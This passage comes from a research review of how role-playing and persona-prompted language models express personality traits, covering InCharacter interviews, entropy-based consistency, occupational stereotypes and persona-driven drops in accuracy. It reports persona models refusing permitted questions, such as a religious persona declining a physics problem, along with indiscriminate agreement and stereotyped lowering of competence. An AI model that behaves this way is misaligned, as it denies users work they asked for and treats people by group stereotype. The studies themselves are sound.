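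The characters came mostly from popular fiction, such as the Harry Potter novels and the video game Genshin Impact, but one, the singer Jim Morrison, was a real person. Each had at least ten ratings on the Personality Database, a website where users vote on characters' personalities. The standard agent ran on GPT-3.5, with a description of the character in its prompt and a store of the character's dialogue from which the software retrieved relevant passages.

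### From a questionnaire item to a score

A language model first rewrites each questionnaire item as a question, and a person checks the result. For example, "Values artistic, aesthetic experiences" becomes "Do you value artistic, aesthetic experiences?" The agent can answer this yes-or-no question at any length and in the character's voice. Each question starts a new conversation.

A second model, the interviewer, then turns the answers into scores. Wang and colleagues tried three ways of doing this. In option conversion, the interviewer reads one answer and picks the rating it implies, from 1 to 5. Dimension-specific conversion works the same way but uses labels that name the trait, such as "4 (Extroverted)" instead of "4 (Agree)". In expert rating, the interviewer gets a definition of the trait and gives one score to each group of answers, usually three or four at a time, and the software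 averages the scores. The researchers hid the character's name from the interviewer so that it could not base its scores on Hermione's reputation, for example, but the agent playing Hermione still had her name.

To check the interviewer, the researchers scored 100 cases by hand for each task. GPT-4's expert ratings were less than a point from the human score in 82 cases, exactly a point off in 14, and more than a point off in 4. With option conversion, the figures were 57, 28 and 15.

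The answer key comes from the votes. If more than 60% of voters call a character extraverted, the character counts as an extravert, and below 40% as an introvert. In between, the researchers leave that trait out for that character. The agent counts as extraverted if its score is above the midpoint of the scale. This gives two measures of accuracy:

- Per-trait accuracy is the share of all the remaining trait labels that the agents match.
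- Full accuracy is the share of characters whose agents match on every remaining trait.

If all five traits remain, flipping a coin would score 50% on the first measure and (1/2)⁵, or about 3%, on the second. The researchers also report the average distance between the agents' scores and those given by two or three invited annotators per character, as a percentage of the scale's length. On a scale from 1 to 5, if an agent scores 3.9 and the annotators gave 4.3, the error is 0.4/4, or 10%.

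Fans rate Zhong Li, a consultant in Genshin Impact who is also a god of rock, as high in openness. When asked for a number on the art item, his agent chose 1, strongly disagree. Its openness score over the whole rating scale was 2.3, below the midpoint and contrary to the fans' rating. In the interview, the agent replied that art is everywhere in his homeland and transcends reality, which option conversion scored as a 5. Its answer about pondering the laws of the universe was less clear, as it admitted to only a fleeting interest. Over all the openness questions, option conversion gave 3.7 and expert rating gave 3.9, both above the midpoint and in line with the fans' rating.

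### Interviews against rating scales

The table shows accuracy in per cent with GPT-4 as the interviewer. The 16Personalities test is a popular online questionnaire that sorts people into four-letter types such as INTJ, so full accuracy on it requires matching only four letters.

| Method | Big Five, per trait | Big Five, full | 16Personalities, per trait | 16Personalities, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
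| Rating scale | 63.3 | 7.3 | 65.6 | 21.9 |
| Rating scale, reasoning first | 67.1 | 9.4 | 66.9 | 24.0 |
| Interview, option conversion | 64.3 | 6.2 | 75.5 | 34.4 |
| Interview, dimension-specific conversion | 72.2 | 14.6 | 80.2 | 45.8 |
| Interview, expert rating | 76.6 | 31.2 | 80.7 | 44.8 |

The paper's headline figure of 80.7% is the best result on the easier test. On the Big Five, fewer than a third of the characters were correct on all five traits, which is roughly what a per-trait accuracy of 76.6% should produce (0.766⁵ ≈ 0.26).

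The interviews clearly did better than the rating scale, but on the Big Five the scoring seems to have mattered more than the interviewing. With plain option conversion, GPT-4 did almost no better with the interviews than with the rating scale. The improvement came when the interviewer was given the trait each answer was supposed to show. On the 16Personalities test, interviewing alone did help, adding about ten points under option conversion.

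Accuracy also varied a lot by trait. With GPT-3.5 as the interviewer, the agents matched the fans 94% of the time on agreeableness, 75% on openness and 74% on conscientiousness. They matched 59% of the time on extraversion and 57% on neuroticism, which is not far above guessing.

The scores also depend on whose labels are used. When Wang and colleagues compared the same Big Five results with their invited annotators' labels instead of the website's, expert rating fell from 76.7% to 67.5% and the rating scale from 63.3% to 60.1%, so the interview's lead shrank from about 13 points to 7. They argue that the website's labels are more accurate because many more people contribute to them. That may be right, but language models also learn from the web and may have picked up the same fans' opinions.

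### Why characters refuse the form

The prompt for Hermione's agent includes an instruction to use her tone, manner and vocabulary, but the rating-scale prompt then restricts the answer to a number. A model can't fully follow both. If it gives only the number, it can't use Hermione's voice, and the answer may reflect the model's training data more than her character. If it stays in character, it may refuse, because some characters wouldn't fill in a questionnaire. Wang and colleagues observed such refusals from characters with noncompliant personalities and scored them as "neutral".

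When a refusal is scored as a neutral answer on a five-point scale, it pulls the agent's average towards 3. An agent that refuses a share *q* of the items and averages *m* on the rest scores (1 − *q*)*m* + 3*q*. This is closer to 3 than *m* is, but on the same side of it unless the agent refuses everything. So refusals blur the differences between characters, but the wrong classifications must come mainly from the ratings that agents did give.

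Interviewing mostly removes the conflict because the agent can answer in conversation, as the role-playing prompt instructs. Even a rude answer is useful. When the interviewer asked Draco Malfoy, Hermione's haughty schoolmate, about the laws of the universe, his agent replied that it had better things to do. That reply might have been a refusal on a form, but in an interview it is evidence of low openness. The scores also varied more across the 32 characters, with an average standard deviation of 1.03 points with expert rating, compared with 0.71 with the rating scale.

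Asking the agent to explain its thinking before choosing a number is a simpler remedy, but it raised accuracy by less than four points. It also made answers to the same item vary more across repeated runs, with the standard deviation rising from about 2% of the scale to about 13%.

Interviewing a weak model does not reliably keep it in character. Agents running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 dropped the role, for example by saying that they were language models, in 0.1% of cases. The rate was 6.6% for Qwen 7B, a small open model, and 14.5% for CharacterGLM, a 6-billion-parameter model trained for role-playing.

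### Descriptions, dialogue and models

Wang and colleagues also varied the character information given to the agent, with GPT-3.5 as the interviewer. This made little difference on the Big Five, where agents scored 71.3% with only the description, 71.3% with only the stored dialogue and 72.0% with both. On the 16Personalities test, agents scored lower with dialogue alone (71.9%) than with the description alone (78.5%) or both (79.3%). Half the characters came from the ChatHaruhi collection and half from RoleLLM, and the two groups scored within about a point of each other.

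The agents on Character.AI, a commercial service, scored 52.2% and 52.9% on the two tests, which is close to chance. The service keeps its model and full character data private, but the agents' answers suggest that they agreed too readily. They agreed with 65.8% of the Big Five questions and disagreed with 17.1%. For example, the Character.AI version of Zhong Li said that he often worried about worst-case scenarios, whereas the ChatHaruhi version replied that worrying solves nothing. Agents that agree with most questions end up near the midpoint, as the indiscriminate agreer did.

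The choice of underlying model mattered as well. These are the per-trait figures for agents with both descriptions and dialogue:

| Underlying model | Big Five | 16Personalities |
|---|---|---|
| CharacterGLM 6B | 54.1 | 52.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 60.5 | 67.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 66.2 | 68.6 |
| Mistral 7B, trained on role-play | 70.1 | 69.4 |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 66.9 | 66.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 68.2 | 71.9 |
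| GPT-3.5 | 72.0 | 79.3 |
| GPT-4 | 73.9 | 76.0 |

The small gaps in this table mean little. Thirty-two characters with five traits each give at most 160 labels, so a result near 72% has a standard error of at least 3.5 points. These results don't distinguish GPT-3.5 from GPT-4, or the two versions of Mistral from each other, and all of these models are now old.

### Remembering Hermione or working her out

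Whether the model infers Hermione's personality or remembers it is crucial for trait transfer, though it won't matter to someone who just wants to chat with her. Her prompt calls her diligent and confident but doesn't mention a taste for art. If her agent's openness score matches the fans' votes, the model may have inferred openness from the rest of the description, or it may have learned it from the large amount of fan discussion in its training data. Only the ability to infer traits would help with Nora.

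Peng and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, tested how much an agent's role-playing depends on the character's name. They replaced the name throughout the prompt with a placeholder meaning "anonymous character", let the agent respond, then put the name back before scoring. Their main benchmark has 77 characters and uses a scoring model, trained in earlier work, to rate Chinese dialogue from 1 to 5. The scores measure the quality of the role-playing, not accuracy on a questionnaire.

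Hiding the character's name had surprisingly little effect on consistency with the character. The average consistency score fell from 3.251 to 3.229 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 2.884 to 2.792 for GPT-4o, and rose from 2.907 to 2.913 for Llama 3.1 405B. Only GPT-4o's drop was statistically significant. On a second benchmark, where a model judge compared pairs of responses, the versions with names won more often.

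These small drops probably understate how much the models remember, because Peng and Chen removed only the name of the character being played. Their anonymous Draco Malfoy still talks about Potter, Longbottom and Gryffindor, which would identify him to most readers, let alone to a language model. They acknowledge that a model may guess the character from such clues.

They then added a four-letter personality type to the anonymous prompts. On the 43 characters with fan-voted types, GPT-4o's consistency score rose from 2.801 to 2.875 with the fans' type, to 2.960 with a type from an interview of the agent, and to 2.975 with one from the agent's own questionnaire answers. Each gain roughly matched or exceeded the loss from hiding the name. Gemini's score rose by at most 0.035, and Llama's fell slightly.

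The personality type more likely helps by prompting a livelier performance than by restoring what the character's name had supplied. The agent's own questionnaire answers can't contain facts about the character that the model didn't already have, yet they helped GPT-4o more than the fans' votes did. GPT-4o's largest gains were in variety of expression (2.020 to 2.938) and in behaviour that fits the persona (2.541 to 3.337), while its accuracy about the character's world fell slightly, from 3.021 to 2.920. Peng and Chen ran these tests only on anonymous characters, so a named Hermione might have benefited just as much.

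Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) test recall more directly in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*. They gave four recent open models different amounts of information about 75 famous people and characters from the Personality Database, then measured six narrow traits through multiple-choice scenarios and free answers. They correlated each persona's six scores with the fans' ratings. The table's ranges run from the weakest model to the strongest. A token is a piece of a word, about four characters long.

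| What the model received | Average length in tokens | Correlation with fans' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Name and stated traits | 364 | 0.84 to 0.91 |
| Name only | 29 | 0.56 to 0.75 |
| Encyclopedia text, name hidden | 11,683 | 0.53 to 0.68 |
| Description written from dialogue, name hidden | 590 | 0.53 to 0.61 |
| Dialogue, name hidden | 2,325 | 0.47 to 0.55 |

Models given only a character's name scored higher than models given thousands of words of biography with the name removed. Models evidently already know what famous characters are like, so high accuracy in *InCharacter* is weak evidence that a model can infer traits from a description. The dialogue results are better evidence of inference, but the dialogue came from Wikiquote, a collection of famous quotations, so a model may well recognise some of the lines.

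### Judging ordinary replies

Interview questions target a trait almost as openly as questionnaire items do. To see whether the questions mattered, Wang and colleagues replaced them with general tasks, such as writing a ten-word disclaimer, and had GPT-4 rate the results. Per-trait accuracy on the Big Five fell from 76.6% to 59.9%. It was 65.0% when the replacements were questions from other psychological scales. Either the characters' personalities barely showed in unrelated text, or GPT-4 was bad at detecting them.

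A better judge would help separate these explanations. Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Understand Personality?*, argue that a model asked for a single overall score overrates fluent, helpful replies that are out of character. Their method, PRISM, infers from the text what sort of persona would have produced it. It separately considers what the speaker thinks the conversation is for (task framing), how the speaker relates to the other person (interpersonal stance), and the wording (linguistic style).

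For each aspect *d*, the judge chooses between three labels. A means that the reply fits the target persona, B that it is unclear, and C that it points elsewhere. PRISM doesn't use the chosen label itself. It takes the judge's log-score *s* for each label and converts the three into probabilities:

*q_d*(A) = exp(*s_d*(A)) / [exp(*s_d*(A)) + exp(*s_d*(B)) + exp(*s_d*(C))].

The final score is the average of *q_d*(A) over the three aspects. Suppose a passenger asks Nora about the weather and she gives a brisk, confident forecast in timid wording. If the probabilities were 0.9, 0.8 and, for style, 0.1, her score would be 0.6, and a reader could tell from the 0.1 that the problem was her style.

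In the hardest of three tests, the judge must score a reply paired with the persona it was written for, such as a highly agreeable speaker, above two near misses. One pairs that persona with a reply written for a different trait, such as high extraversion, and the other pairs the original reply with the wrong persona. With Qwen2.5 as the judge, PRISM succeeded in 68.2% of cases, compared with 36.5% when the same model scored directly from 1 to 5. GPT-5.4, a far stronger model, succeeded in 46.6% with direct scoring, even after reasoning through the same three aspects. Human raters succeeded in 75.0% of a sample of 50 cases.

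Much of that gap comes from ties. A five-point scale produces many equal scores, and this measure counts a tie as a failure, whereas PRISM's probabilities almost never tie. Llama 3.1 got only 3.9% with direct scoring, although random scores without ties would get 33%. Li and colleagues also report a measure that compares the match with one near miss at a time and counts a tie as half a success. On that measure, PRISM with Qwen2.5 scored 80.9%, direct scoring with the same model 71.7%, GPT-5.4 79.1% and the human raters 90.5%. PRISM therefore still improves a small judge when ties get half credit, and brings it roughly level with the much larger GPT-5.4.

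The breakdown by aspect is also fairly informative. In 63% to 75% of cases, depending on the test, the aspect PRISM scored lowest was one that human annotators had marked as out of character. However, the method needs the judge's internal probabilities, which aren't available for many commercial models.

### Personas that nobody has rated

PRISM still needs a target persona to compare the text with, and *InCharacter* needs fans of the character. A developer who builds a persona from an ordinary person's chat history, for instance to test a chatbot on simulated customers, has neither. Zhang and colleagues designed their method for this situation. They have the persona describe itself, then check whether its choices and answers fit the description.

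The persona describes itself in an 18-item questionnaire on six narrow traits: assertiveness, respectfulness, productiveness, emotional volatility, intellectual curiosity and creative imagination. It completes the questionnaire five times, with the items in a different order each time, and the median is used. It then chooses what to do in 30 everyday scenarios. Each option has a preset score, so no judge is needed. Finally, it answers 18 open questions about concrete behaviour, and another model rates each answer three times. Consistency is the correlation, across the six traits, between the self-reported scores and the scores from the scenarios or the free answers.

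For the 75 famous personas, average consistency rose from 0.74 when the model had only dialogue to 0.92 when the prompt stated the traits. The five kinds of prompt ranked in the same order for consistency as for agreement with fans, with encyclopedia text and dialogue-based descriptions nearly tied. For personas built from anonymous chats, a summary of the chat usually produced more consistent behaviour than the raw conversation. This doesn't show that the summary is more faithful to the user, since a simplified character is easier to play consistently.

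Contrary to *InCharacter*'s findings, the personas' questionnaire answers matched the fans' ratings slightly better (a correlation of 0.62) than their scenario choices (0.57) or free answers (0.52). Newer models may be better at answering questionnaires in character. The measure is also more forgiving, because a correlation ignores a general lean towards high or low scores, whereas *InCharacter* penalises any score on the wrong side of the midpoint. With 75 personas, the differences are too small to show which method is best.

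A persona can also be consistent but wrong. When the models had only dialogue or a description based on it, their self-reports correlated with the fans' ratings at about 0.30. Yet with raw dialogue, their scenario choices correlated with those self-reports at 0.81 for real people and 0.68 for fictional characters. The same model produces all three sets of answers from the same prompt, so a misreading of the character can affect them all equally.

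Zhang and colleagues therefore checked whether the consistency was specific to each persona by finding which of the 75 self-descriptions best fit a persona's scenario choices. The best fit was the persona's own description 15% of the time, compared with 1.3% by chance. For free answers, it was 10%. A persona's consistency also weakly predicted its agreement with the fans. The correlation was 0.22 when the researchers left out the prompts that gave the character's name and measured consistency and agreement in different formats. The method is more useful for choosing between ways of writing a persona than for certifying an individual persona.

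## Personas tested on traits they were never given

A model that plays Hermione well may be drawing on training data about her. Testing which traits a model adds by itself requires unknown characters with almost no description. *Are Economists Always More Introverted?* (Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens, 2025) used 44 such characters, each created with the sentence "You are a character who is [persona]", where the persona could be as short as "sad" or "a nurse". The study measured every character on the traits in its prompt and on many others that the prompt left out.

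### Forty-four characters and four questionnaires

The personas fall into four categories, and each category has its own questionnaire.

| Category | Personas | Questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | happy, sad | A happiness survey by the psychologists Sonja Lyubomirsky and Heidi Lepper |
| Occupation | pilot, economist, actor, nurse, CEO, sales assistant | A survey by the psychologist John Holland, who sorted jobs into six types |
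| Personality | all 32 combinations of high and low on the Big Five | Big Five Inventory |
| Politics | economically left or right, combined with socially libertarian or authoritarian | Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz |

Every persona took all four questionnaires, so the experiment also measured the sad character's politics and the economist's mood. The characters also produced essays, social media posts, single replies to open questions, such as one about taste in music, and slightly longer chats. In the longer chats, a very small model responded to the character's first reply, and the character then spoke again. Five open models played the characters: Qwen-2.5 32B, Ministral 8B and three versions of Llama with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Each ran five times.

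The researchers used the questionnaires' scoring keys to place each character above or below the midpoint. (For occupation, they took whichever of Holland's six types scored highest.) To score everything other than the questionnaires, they used GPT-4o as a judge. It read the text and chose between "happy" and "sad", "extrovert" and "introvert", and so on. It also rated its confidence from 1 to 4, and the researchers counted any choice rated 1 or 2 as neutral.

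On 100 examples that the researchers labelled by hand, Cohen's kappa between their labels and the judge's was 0.68. Kappa corrects for chance agreement and equals (*p* − *e*)/(1 − *e*), where *p* is the share of labels that match and *e* is the share expected to match by chance. For a choice between two equally common labels, *e* is 0.5, so a kappa of 0.68 means that 84% of the labels matched. This agreement is decent, but the judge, like any model judge, may share the stereotypes of the models it rates and, for example, label a gloomy writer an introvert.

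### Entropy as a measure of consistency

Reusens and colleagues measure consistency with Shannon entropy, which is low when the labels pile up on one option and high when they scatter. If *P*(*x*) is the share of labels that fall on option *x*, and there are *n* options, the score is

*H* = −Σ *P*(*x*) log *P*(*x*) / log *n*.

Dividing by log *n* keeps the score between 0 and 1, so that a choice between two moods and a choice among six occupations share a scale. Suppose that a character takes the happiness survey five times and comes out happy four times and sad once. Then

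*H* = −(0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2) / log₂ 2 = 0.26 + 0.46 = 0.72.

Five identical labels would give a score of 0. Just one different label moves the score most of the way to 1, so the measure is rather strict.

Neutral labels count as if they were spread evenly over the options, so high entropy can mean either that a character's answers contradict each other or that they favor none of the options. Four "happy" labels and one neutral become shares of 0.9 and 0.1, which give an entropy score of 0.47. Five neutral labels give a score of 1, the same as a character who is happy half the time and unhappy the other half.

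This table shows the averages for Llama-3.3 70B, the largest of the five models. The columns are the traits the prompt assigned, and the rows are the traits the researchers measured. The bold diagonal shows the scores for the assigned traits.

| Measured | Happiness personas | Occupation personas | Personality personas | Political personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | **0.07** | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
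| Occupation | 0.62 | **0.23** | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Personality | 0.23 | 0.16 | **0.27** | 0.26 |
| Politics | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.71 | **0.40** |

The politics row mostly reflects characters not expressing political views. Reusens and colleagues found by reading the outputs that such views rarely come up when someone asks a character about music, and Qwen's scores are consistent with this. For its happy and sad personas, political entropy averaged 0.80 over the five kinds of output, with a standard deviation of 0.45. Five values between 0 and 1 can hardly have that average and spread unless one is about 0 and the other four are about 1. The one near 0 is presumably the questionnaire, which forces a character onto one side of the midpoint. In the other four kinds of output, the judge found no consistent political leaning.

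### Steady answers without any transfer

The occupation personas were at least as steady in mood (0.05, top row) as the personas whose prompt mentioned mood (0.07), although a prompt such as "You are a character who is a pilot" doesn't mention it. The likely reason is that the model writes cheerfully unless the prompt suggests another mood, which a job title doesn't, rather than that it associates pilots, economists and nurses with the same cheerful temperament. The 0.05 therefore shouldn't be read as evidence that an assigned occupation strongly affects happiness.

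So low entropy on an unassigned trait may come from the default persona rather than the assigned one. The default affects the whole table. Nearly all of the reduction in Llama's entropy from assigning traits comes from occupation and politics, subjects the model says little about until someone brings them up. Averaged over all four rows, entropy was 0.24 for assigned traits and 0.42 for unassigned ones, but in the happiness and personality rows alone, the averages were 0.17 and 0.19.

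Assigning a trait can even make it less consistent. Personality varied more when the prompt set it (entropy 0.27) than when the prompt only set a job (0.16). Half of the 32 personality prompts ask for an antagonistic character and half for an unconscientious one, and the models had trouble sustaining either. An agreeable nurse is easier to sustain because the models are agreeable by default. Reusens and colleagues attribute the difficulty to social desirability bias, which they find in essays and posts as well as in questionnaires.

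Transfer can be seen only by comparing personas. Suppose the happy and the sad character each get five labels for agreeableness, all of them "agreeable". Both have an entropy of 0, and the assigned mood has made no difference. Now suppose the happy character is labelled extraverted four times in five and the sad one only once. Each has an entropy of 0.72, which looks poor, but the mood has clearly affected how sociable the characters seem.

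The same formula can separate the two cases if we pool the labels from both characters, compute the entropy of the pool, and subtract the average of the two separate entropies. The result is 0 − 0 = 0 for agreeableness and 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 for extraversion, where the pooled labels are split evenly. This quantity, called mutual information, measures how much knowing a label reduces uncertainty about which persona produced it. Reusens and colleagues use a simpler remedy and report each persona's average position between the two poles of a trait, from 0 to 1, so readers can compare opposites directly.

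### What changed between opposite personas

Those averages do show transfer. The researchers treat Qwen's results as representative because they correlate at 0.70 on average with the other models' results. In Qwen, sad personas were more introverted, less conscientious and less open than happy ones. The judge was also most likely to give the sad character an artistic occupation and the happy one a social occupation, such as nursing. Economically right-wing and socially authoritarian personas were less agreeable than their opposites. Among the six occupations, every character was extraverted except the economist, who was more introverted, which is the source of the paper's title.

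According to the paper, three things influence how consistent a trait is. The first is the assignment itself, which the models mostly followed. The second is stereotype, or what the model associates with the assigned trait, such as sadness with introversion. The third is the model's default persona, which takes over when the prompt doesn't specify a trait and no stereotype applies. In most of these models, the default persona is happy, agreeable, conscientious, open and calm, and its politics are slightly left economically and on the libertarian side.

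Five richer descriptions from PersonaHub, a public collection, gave much the same result. One was "a middle-aged woman who can't understand the appeal of tattoos" and another was a data scientist who builds search engines. None of the descriptions listed personality traits, but Qwen's personality entropy for these characters ranged from 0.13 to 0.27, and nearly all the characters were pleasant and organised. Only one, a fan of Bristol's underground music scene, was an extravert. Extraversion therefore seems to depend on the description more than agreeableness does, and it is probably the best trait to test for real inference.

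The experiment would be easier to interpret if it included a condition with no persona, because the model's default could then be measured directly rather than inferred from what unrelated personas share. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) includes such a condition, along with prompts that set the six traits of the HEXACO model, a relative of the Big Five that adds honesty and humility, to high or low. In all three models tested, each trait scored highest under the high prompt and lowest under the low one, with the default in between. As the paper points out, changing traits one at a time doesn't show that they keep the relations they have in people. For example, a model could pass this test and still make every sad character an introvert, or make none of them introverts.

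Some evidence on how traits relate comes from models trained to show a trait rather than prompted with a persona. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) reports that the side effects on other traits partly resembled human trait correlations, with a correlation of 0.32 for models fine-tuned on examples. Side effects in other models given the same training were a better predictor of a model's side effects. This suggests that the models share associations between traits that overlap only loosely with human personality.

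*Persona Perspectives* (2026) looks for the source of such associations in a model's activations. It represents each contrast (cold versus warm, say) as a direction in activation space. Pushing the activations a distance *s* along one direction changes their position along another by *s* cos θ, where θ is the angle between the directions and cos θ is their cosine similarity. A push along one direction therefore shouldn't affect the position along a perpendicular one, but should change it almost as much along a nearly parallel one. The researchers gave the model a liberal or a conservative persona, pushed along one direction and measured the spillover onto another. Cosine similarity under the same persona predicted the spillover with a correlation of 0.59 for the liberal persona and 0.74 for the conservative one.

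A persona seems to change which traits go together, and the differences between the two personas in these groupings predicted the differences in their spillovers quite well, with a correlation of 0.69 over 1,056 pairs. But similarities measured under the ordinary helpful-assistant persona predicted spillover nearly as well as the persona's own, with correlations of 0.54 and 0.64. Much of the spillover pattern evidently existed before anyone assigned a persona.

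### The gap disappears in conversation

In questionnaires, essays and social media posts, assigned traits were significantly more consistent than unassigned ones (*p* < 0.001). In the two chat tasks, the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.10 for single replies and 0.09 for longer chats). Reusens and colleagues take this as a warning about using personas in realistic conversation, where assigning a trait in the prompt may not make it more consistent than a trait the prompt never mentions.

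The warning is reasonable, but a *p*-value of 0.10 in a one-sided test isn't evidence that the two are equal. With a modest number of comparisons, the test may well have missed a small difference. Consistency fell for both kinds of trait in chat because a reply about favourite bands, for example, gives a socially authoritarian character little chance to show that trait. The entropy measure counts such replies as inconsistent, although someone chatting with the character would be unlikely to notice anything wrong. Longer chats did slightly better than single replies, presumably because the second turn gave the character more chance to show its traits.

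### When a stereotype is accurate

Whether it is reasonable to guess Nora Pell's sociability from her job depends partly on how closely occupation and personality are related in real people. *Personality Profiles of 263 Occupations* (Anni, Vainik and Mõttus, 2024) compared the self-rated traits of about 59,000 Estonian adults. After adjusting for age and gender, occupation accounted for 7% of the variation in openness, 4% in extraversion, 3% in neuroticism, and 2% each in agreeableness and conscientiousness.

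Many of the differences run in the expected direction. Earlier British studies that Anni and colleagues summarise found that managers were high in extraversion, creative workers were highest in neuroticism, and people in science and technology were lowest in extraversion. The University of Edinburgh's *Personality traits that typify job roles revealed in study* adds that lorry drivers and employees of religious organisations were among the least liberal people in the Estonian sample. The models' extraverted CEO matches the finding on managers, but this means little because the same model also made the pilot, the actor and the nurse extraverts.

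The model's guess that economists are introverted is harder to judge. Marginal Revolution's *Are economists really extroverted?* (2018) quotes a review by the psychologist Anna Vedel in which economics students scored high on extraversion, along with students of law, politics and medicine. This casts doubt on the guess, but students aren't working economists, and those who go on to do research may be more like the introverted scientists.

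Even a stereotype with the right direction can be far too strong. If occupation explains 4% of the variation in extraversion, the occupational averages have a standard deviation of √0.04, or 0.2, of the spread among individuals. Take a job whose average is one such step above the overall average. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 58% of the people in that job are more extraverted than the average person, and 42% are less. A crowd of such people, split at the average, would have an entropy of 0.98. Llama's personality entropy for its occupation personas was 0.16, which is what a split of about 98 to 2 would give. (The comparison is rough because the questionnaire splits people at the midpoint of the scale and not at the human average, and because the 0.16 averages over five traits.)

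Whether that is a fault depends on the persona's purpose. A game designer who wants one ferry captain is happy for the character to be sociable in every appearance. A social scientist who runs the prompt "You are a ferry captain" a thousand times to simulate a thousand captains will get nearly the same captain each time, and may report a difference between occupations many times larger than the real one.

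A group average may also be wrong for a particular person, who may be an exception. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) tested this on users rather than personas, by having twelve models infer the profiles of 150 invented users. A model judge rated 44.8% of the inferences as unsupported when the user fitted a stereotype and 37.0% when the user defied one. All twelve models had a higher rate for the stereotypical users. The rate for users who were neither typical nor atypical was 43.9%, almost as high as for the stereotypical ones, so the models seem to have assumed that users were typical until something in the profile contradicted it. In every group, most of the unsupported inferences were fabrications that were not based on a stereotype.

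Accuracy also can't determine what a persona should affect. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) propose rules for tasks with correct answers: an expert in the subject should do at least as well as the model with no persona, answers should improve with more relevant expertise or education, and irrelevant details such as a name should make no difference. By these rules, a persona that fails at chemistry because it has only primary schooling is faithful, but one that fails because it is called Gustavo is not.

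### Personas and reasoning

Competence is also an unassigned trait, and experimenters can measure it without a personality questionnaire. Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) reported the best-known early experiment in *Bias Runs Deep*, using models that are now outdated. They assigned 19 personas, defined by race, gender, religion, disability or politics, to ChatGPT-3.5 and three other models, and tested them on 24 question sets in subjects from mathematics to law. They averaged nine runs for each persona and subject, covering three wordings of the persona prompt.

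When asked directly, ChatGPT-3.5 responded that disability has no bearing on mathematical ability. But its accuracy across all subjects was 33% lower on average, in relative terms, with a physically disabled persona than with an able-bodied one, and the difference was significant on 23 of the 24 datasets. The comparison is between two opposite personas, so the default persona can't explain the gap. A religious persona also scored more than 35% below a persona described only as "a human", whereas the personas of a man, a woman and a Caucasian person showed no significant drop.

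Many of the errors were refusals, including 58% of the disabled persona's errors. The religious persona refused a physics question because, it said, its concerns were faith and morality. Excluding every question that either persona being compared had refused narrowed the gaps but didn't close them. On college mathematics, the Donald Trump supporter persona still did 39% worse than the Barack Obama supporter persona. Instructions not to refuse or not to stereotype had little or no effect. Giving the persona relevant expertise did help, for example by making it a physically disabled historian for history questions, but that only works if the subject is known in advance.

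One of the three prompts Gupta and colleagues used told the model to mirror the persona's "knowledge and abilities", and the others demanded strict faithfulness to the role. They were practically inviting the model to guess how clever each kind of person is. The experiment is therefore a good test of what the model associated with these groups, but a weaker guide to what happens when a persona is incidental to the task. GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest model they tried, still showed a significant drop in performance for 42% of the personas.

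Luz de Araujo and colleagues used much blander prompts on nine open models and 27 tasks. Their irrelevant personas had only a name or a favourite colour, and in the worst case accuracy fell by almost 30 percentage points. The measure uses the worst result among a dozen names or half a dozen colours, so it exaggerates the effect of a typical name. Expert personas were safer, and helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert.

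Cao, Sun and Yue (2026) extended Gupta and colleagues' work from answering questions to agents that act over many steps. In *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, they gave 23 demographic and professional personas to GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B and had the models do simulated housework, shop online, play a card game, run operating-system commands and query databases. The largest change was in the card game, where DeepSeek's score fell from 71.2 with no persona to 45.0 with the persona of someone from Africa. Database and operating-system scores usually changed by only a few points.

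Cao and colleagues interpret the changes as social stereotypes, but the card-game scores don't look much like a stereotype:

| Model | No persona | Black | White | Asian | From Africa | From Europe | From America |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.2 | 70.9 | 66.7 | 67.0 | 70.6 | 70.1 | 59.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.2 | 65.6 | 77.0 | 47.8 | 45.0 | 58.7 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 61.7 | 45.8 | 37.9 | 57.9 | 45.5 | 52.0 | 49.6 |

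Among the personas, the white one gave DeepSeek its best score and Qwen its worst, and the American one gave GPT-4o-mini its worst. Two of the models scored lower with every persona in the table than with none. The condition without a persona also lacked the short opening exchange that introduced the role, so some of the drop may come from the exchange itself. A neutral persona like Gupta and colleagues' "human" would have separated the effect of the exchange from that of the persona. The differences between personas are large, up to 32 points for DeepSeek, and a developer would want to know about them whatever their cause.

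The housework results are weaker still. GPT-4o-mini usually succeeded on 52% of the tasks. Its success rate fell to 88% of that level when it played a man and rose to 108% when it played a woman, which Cao and colleagues connect with stereotypes about domestic skill. All the reported success rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests there were 50 tasks. If so, the model failed three more tasks than usual as a man and two fewer as a woman.

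Demographic personas hardly matter on some tasks. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026) had three recent models label hate speech while playing people of different ethnicities, genders and ages. Even with the best-performing personas, each model's accuracy was within about 1.5 points of its accuracy without a persona.

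## Predicting real people's answers on other questionnaires

Researchers can check a model's guesses about a real person against that person's own answers, which they can't do for an invented economist. They show the model part of what the person said, have it answer other questions as that person, and compare the two sets of answers. The respondents are anonymous volunteers, so the model can't rely on already knowing about them, as it can with Hermione Granger, and a stereotype helps only as far as it is true of them. Real respondents are therefore the strongest test of whether a model can infer traits it wasn't assigned.

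Traits are only loosely related in people, so even a perfect method couldn't predict all of a person's answers on other questionnaires from twenty answers. A model's accuracy therefore has to be judged against the best accuracy possible from those answers, or against how consistently people repeat their own answers.

### From twenty answers to nine questionnaires

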